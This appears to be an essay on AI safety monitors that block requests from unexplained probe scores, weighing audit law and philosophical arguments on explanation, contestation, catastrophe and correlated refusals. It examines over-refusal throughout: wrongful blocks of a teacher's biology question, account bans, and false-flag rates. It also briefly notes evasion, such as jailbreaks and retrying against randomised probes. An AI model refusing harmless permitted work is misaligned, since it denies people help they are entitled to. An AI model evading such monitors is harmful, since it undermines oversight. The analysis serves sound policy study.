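New York City has required statistical audits like this since 2023 for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer publishes a summary. Nobody has to explain why the tool rejected a particular applicant. Compliance has been poor, partly because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

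State laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophes. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors will presumably check whether a company's safeguards stop dangerous uses. A company could pass such an audit even if its monitor also blocked many harmless requests, such as those from biology teachers.

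European law comes closer. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and demand access to them, including their source code. It may do this to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. Those risks include harm to fundamental rights, so an investigation could cover wrongful refusals, but only widespread or discriminatory ones would attract attention.

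The Digital Services Act is the better route for auditing ChatGPT's search function. The largest services have to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. The auditors check compliance with the Act's duties, including the Article 15 duty to report error indicators, so they could ask how OpenAI calculated its figures and whether these included false flags. The Commission can also require a company to explain how its algorithmic systems work and how it tested them.

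Under Article 40, independent researchers vetted by a national regulator can request a very large service's internal data to study systemic risks, which in this Act also include effects on fundamental rights. A linguist, for example, could ask for flag rates by language. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

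## The arguments for and against acting without an explanation

An audit can measure how often a monitor is wrong, but it can't settle whether a company wrongs the teacher by refusing her because of a score nobody can explain. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about such cases. Most of them write about loans, jobs, welfare or medicine, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a chatbot.

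### What people need reasons for

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. It covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them and getting mistakes corrected. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
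2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives, at a cost that everyone involved can reasonably accept.
4. So people have a right to explanations from those institutions.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not an adequate substitute for an explanation. She gives the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was turned down for all of them after personality tests, and learned only, from a friend, that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Most people would not have known how to use such a result, and a score of 0.73 is no more useful to the teacher.

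Vredenburgh wants a fairly modest kind of explanation, in which institutions state their rules in general terms, say why the rules are appropriate, and provide free experts to help people use this information. In Australia, a welfare system wrongly told people they owed money because it assumed they had earned their yearly income in equal instalments. Once campaigners publicised the method, seasonal workers could show that their debts were mistaken, even without explanations of their individual cases. A chatbot company could similarly publish the rules of its biology filter. But it could not explain its probe this way, because "we compare your activations with those of harmful examples" contains no step that the teacher could dispute.

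The right doesn't apply when the stakes are low or people can easily avoid the institution. The teacher loses ten minutes and can open a textbook, so she probably has no such right. The freelance programmer facing a ban has a much stronger claim, especially if her clients expect her to use the company's model. When an institution imposes serious harms, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* similarly limits its objection to opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) instead bases a right against businesses on trust, and that right might also protect customers who are free to leave.

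Telling the teacher which change would have let her question pass has a hidden drawback, which Pamuk describes in *Beyond Transparency* when discussing governments. If a child-protection algorithm told parents what to change to keep their child, they would have to obey even though they couldn't judge whether the advice made sense. The teacher has far less at stake, but if she learns to write "illness" instead of "toxin", she is also adapting to a system she can't question. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system by standards that citizens have set through politics. A company could offer something similar even if its probe is opaque. It would have to say why it restricts toxicology, how many harmless questions it accepts refusing for each attack it stops, and who made that choice.

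### The right to contest

Legal scholars tend to start from the mistakes automated systems make. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron describes how programmers in Colorado wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software, which then decided hundreds of thousands of cases wrongly. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that people should be able to challenge significant automated decisions, and look for models in existing procedures, such as the one for disputing a credit card charge.

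Both works support the argument that an automated system must let people contest its decisions if it is to be accurate and fair. Such systems make errors that their operators don't notice. The person affected often has the facts that would expose an error, but she can use them only if she knows about the decision and someone is required to consider her reply.

This argument fits the teacher well, because she has the lesson plan and the company doesn't. But it supports notice and a review more directly than an explanation of the score. A customer disputing a card charge needs to know the amount and the shop, not how the bank's software works. Colorado's errors were also in rules that someone could compare with the law. The probe has no such rules, so the teacher can contest only the company's written policy and how it applies to her question.

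Even if a review gets her an answer, she may still want a reason, as Patro did. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that government bodies respect people's agency partly by giving them adequate reasons. If companies have the same duty, they fail in it when they refuse someone without giving a reason, even if the refusal is correct.

### Whether other safeguards would do

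There is generally no right to an explanation, argue Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*. Their case has this form:

1. A right to an explanation needs an important good that explanations are the best way to secure.
2. In most cases the explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or a worse way to secure the good than something else.
3. The remaining cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.
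4. So there is no general right to an explanation.

Each possibility in the second premise can arise with a probe. The teacher no longer needs an explanation if a second check clears her question, and she cannot get one if nobody knows what the score responds to. If the probe scores second-language English too high, comparing error rates will show this more reliably than many individual explanations.

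The claim about rarity is easier to doubt. If an explanation were the only way to catch the mistake in one flag out of a thousand, a service with 500,000 flags a day would have 500 people a day who needed an explanation, and nobody could identify them in advance. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that better monitors and appeals would help far more people for the same effort. That seems right for refusals but less convincing for bans, where one uncaught mistake can make someone lose their livelihood.

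### Accuracy instead of explanation

In a 2019 essay on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London argued that patients are better off with a system that works than with one that doctors can explain:

1. Medicine often knows that a treatment works without knowing why.
2. Where causes are poorly understood, tests of results are more reliable than theories.
3. Choosing an understandable system over a more accurate one can therefore harm patients.
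4. So doctors may rely on an opaque system if careful tests have shown that it is accurate at the task.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies based on a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false.

A probe that catches attacks a text monitor misses is somewhat like aspirin, which doctors prescribed before anyone knew how it worked. But London attaches strict conditions to using unexplained medical systems. Developers should test them on varied real-world data, compare them with the alternatives, measure outcomes that matter to patients, and keep checking them after release. AI companies' published tests mostly measure whether a monitor recognises harmful requests. The equivalent of a patient's recovery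 would be a prevented attack, which is much harder to count.

London also insists that a system be used only for the task its developers tested. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed care would have been a serious mistake. Similarly, a company that has tested its probe on requests needs separate evidence before using the flags to decide which people are dangerous.

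The comparison with medicine also fails because a patient takes a drug for her own benefit, can usually decline it, and may notice if it doesn't work. A refusal burdens the teacher for the benefit of strangers, and if it was a mistake, the company may never find out. Proven accuracy is a good reason to run the monitor, but the company should still listen to the people the monitor stops.

### Whether humans do any better

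Human decision-makers are often opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics demand more of machines than any person could provide. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes their argument but gives it a compact form:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
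3. So the worry is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with evidence that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. For example, a loan officer may favour an applicant because she is well dressed, then sincerely give her income as the reason.

They still think there should be some right to an explanation, but that it should resemble the explanations people give each other. We say that Mary stayed home because she was saving for a house, without describing the state of her neurons. By this standard, the company should tell the teacher what it objects to in her question but can leave out the activations.

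But a human reason is useful even when it isn't the real one, because it commits the person who gives it. A reviewer has to withdraw a reason if the teacher shows that it doesn't apply, but a score of 0.73 creates no such commitment. A loan officer also judges a limited number of applicants, while a single probe can screen everyone who uses a model. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation, so the double standard may sometimes be justified.

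### The argument from catastrophe

Companies' best argument for acting on an unexplained score is that the alternative could be mass death:

1. Answering a flagged request could help someone kill a great many people.
2. Blocking it makes this substantially less likely.
3. A wrongly blocked user loses little.
4. If the company had to explain the score first, it could not block the request in time.
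5. So the company may block the request on a score it cannot explain.

People with different moral views could accept this. Someone who adds up harms and benefits can weigh many small losses against a small chance of an enormous one. Vredenburgh asks instead whether a policy can be justified to each person, and a future victim has a far more serious complaint than a teacher who lost ten minutes.

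The conclusion depends heavily on how many attacks the monitor prevents. The earlier cost calculation assumed that one in a million answered harmful requests leads to an attack costing $10 billion. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, of which 20,000 are harmful, and its monitor catches 18,000 of those. The assumption then implies, implausibly, that the monitor would prevent six or seven attacks a year and that the requests it missed would cause another about every 16 months.

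Suppose instead that the monitor prevents one attack a century and wrongly refuses about 500,000 requests a day. At $10 each, these refusals cost $1.8 billion a year, or about $180 billion over the century. The monitor would be worth running to prevent an engineered pandemic, which could cost trillions, but not to prevent a $10 billion attack. The second check from the earlier base-rate example would lower the break-even point to just under $10 billion. So for all but the very worst disasters, the argument from catastrophe may work only if the company checks its flags.

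These figures assume that a blocked attacker gives up, but the attacker may find a jailbreak, use another company's model or go to a library. If nine out of ten blocked attackers succeed anyway, the break-even point without a second check rises from $180 billion to $1.8 trillion. When weaker models can produce the same answer, as Anthropic found with the cyberattack technique it later blocked on Fable 5, a block prevents almost nothing. A block is worth much more when the model provides something the attacker can't get elsewhere, or when an attack needs so many answers that a few refusals would ruin it.

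The risk of catastrophe can excuse refusing without a reason, but not hiding the refusal or ignoring an appeal. The danger lies in the answer, so once the system has withheld it, the company can tell the teacher that a biology check blocked the answer, and have somebody read her question, without helping a poisoner. The company may still withhold details that would help attackers.

The argument doesn't extend easily to fraud either. Most frauds cause limited losses, and victims can sometimes recover the money. If 3.5% of flags are correct and each wrong refusal costs $10, blocking is worthwhile when each correct block prevents at least about $280 of loss. A convincing scam aimed at pensioners may well meet that threshold, but the case for blocking it rests on an ordinary comparison of costs, not on the risk of catastrophe. Fraud is also common enough for a company to measure how often its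 flags are right, so the company has less excuse for trusting a score it hasn't checked.

Competition is an even weaker reason to act without an explanation, despite the safety reason that Anthropic gave for restricting help with rival language models. An answer about chip design could lead to mass death only through a long series of other people's decisions, and the company benefits from the block whether or not the danger is real. A business may decline to help its competitors, but it should then cite its terms of service. It should do the same for minor breaches of those terms, because it wrote the rules and can tell the user which one she broke.

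### When every provider refuses the same people

The teacher can try another chatbot. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider what changes when trying elsewhere no longer helps. They begin by conceding that one arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no right to sensible hiring. The problem comes with scale:

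1. Excluding someone from much of an important area of life harms her in a way that needs a justification.
2. If many organisations use the same system, or systems trained on similar data, they tend to exclude the same people.
3. An arbitrary criterion cannot justify that exclusion.
4. So arbitrary decisions that would be acceptable from one organisation can be wrongful when nearly all of them make the same ones.

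Suppose three companies run the leading models, and each one's monitor wrongly flags 6.7% of harmless security questions, the rate Kramár and colleagues found for Google's probe. If the monitors' errors are independent, all three will flag about one harmless question in 3,300. If they make exactly the same errors, all three will flag one in 15. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. Companies train their monitors separately, but some errors probably overlap because the companies worry about the same subjects and often use language models to label the examples.

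For now, the teacher can turn to other models, since most of those that Marshall and colleagues tested answered nearly all of the harmless biology prompts. A refused question about tetanus is also a much smaller loss than exclusion from jobs or loans, the harms that concern Creel and Hellman. The argument would be much stronger if AI companies shared lists of banned users, or if employers required tools that only a few companies could supply. A programmer banned by all of those companies because of one uninterpretable pattern in her requests would then be in the position Creel and Hellman describe.

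The arguments from scale and catastrophe conflict here. A block prevents little harm if the attacker can use another company's model, so it works best when every provider blocks the same requests. But a mistaken block also does the most damage to a harmless user when no other provider will accept the request. Governments or companies that coordinate their restrictions therefore have more reason to coordinate how they correct errors too.

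Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness. Two equally accurate hiring systems may each find nine of the ten best candidates and miss a different one. If employers chose between such systems at random for each decision, the same candidate wouldn't lose every time. AI companies could easily do the same with probes, since training a probe from different random starting points gives different versions. But randomness would help attackers. If each version had an independent 10% chance of missing a given request, someone who sent it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. For dangerous requests, a second check of a different kind is a better way to avoid repeating one probe's mistakes.

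### Four policies

A company could respond to these arguments with a policy of never acting on unexplained signals, of using them only to trigger a check, of acting on them in limited ways, or of acting freely once it has proved their accuracy. The policies treat the same flag very differently:

| Policy | The teacher's question | An attack that only the probe detects | The programmer's account |
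|---|---|---|---|
| Never act on an unexplained signal | Answered | Answered | Stays open |
| Act only to trigger a reviewable check | Answered after a pause, if the check is good | Answered | Stays open unless the check finds a breach |
| Act alone, but only reversibly and with notice | Refused, but she knows and can ask for a review | Refused | Stays open, perhaps with temporary limits |
| Act freely if accuracy is proven | Refused, perhaps without notice | Refused | The company may close it |

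Rudin's case for interpretable models supports **never acting on an unexplained signal**, and Vredenburgh's argument supports it where the stakes are high. This policy would spare the teacher, but the company would miss attacks it cannot otherwise detect, such as most of the hidden instructions that Zenity Labs' probe caught. It also gives companies an incentive to attach plausible explanations to decisions actually based on the score, so users would receive more explanations, including more false ones.

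**Using the signal only to trigger a reviewable check** has support from both sides of the debate. It gives people the written reason they need to contest a decision. It also fits Karlan and Kugelberg's argument, since a check often protects the user better than an explanation of the score would. However, the check adds some delay and computing, and it lets through any attacks it wrongly clears. If it confirms nearly every flag, the company is in effect acting on the score alone, so auditors would need to know how often the check rejects the probe's flags.

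The argument from catastrophe best supports **letting the monitor act alone, but only if its action is reversible and it notifies the user**. This policy stops attacks that no other monitor can recognise and lets harmless users object afterwards. However, its burden falls repeatedly on the same people, such as a toxicologist who loses hours to appeals over a year even if the company reverses every refusal. Reversal also comes too late for a teacher if nobody reads the appeal before class begins. Attackers learn from the notice which attempts failed, though they would often learn this from the missing answer anyway.

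London's argument partly supports **acting freely if accuracy is proven**, provided the company has tested the monitor for the action it wants to take. Bans require very high accuracy. Suppose that banning a dangerous user prevents $10,000 of expected harm and wrongly banning the programmer costs her $20,000. At least two in three flags would then have to be correct for bans to prevent as much harm as they cause. If 20 exchanges per million are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them, it can raise at most nine false flags per million, about 55 times fewer than in the base-rate example.

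The company could show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low by running about 330,000 harmless requests through the monitor without getting a flag. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the probe. A large service handles that many requests in half a minute, so the test is feasible. But if only 1% of the requests came from people who write second-language English, zero flags would show only that their false positive rate was below about 0.09%, which is a hundred times the limit.
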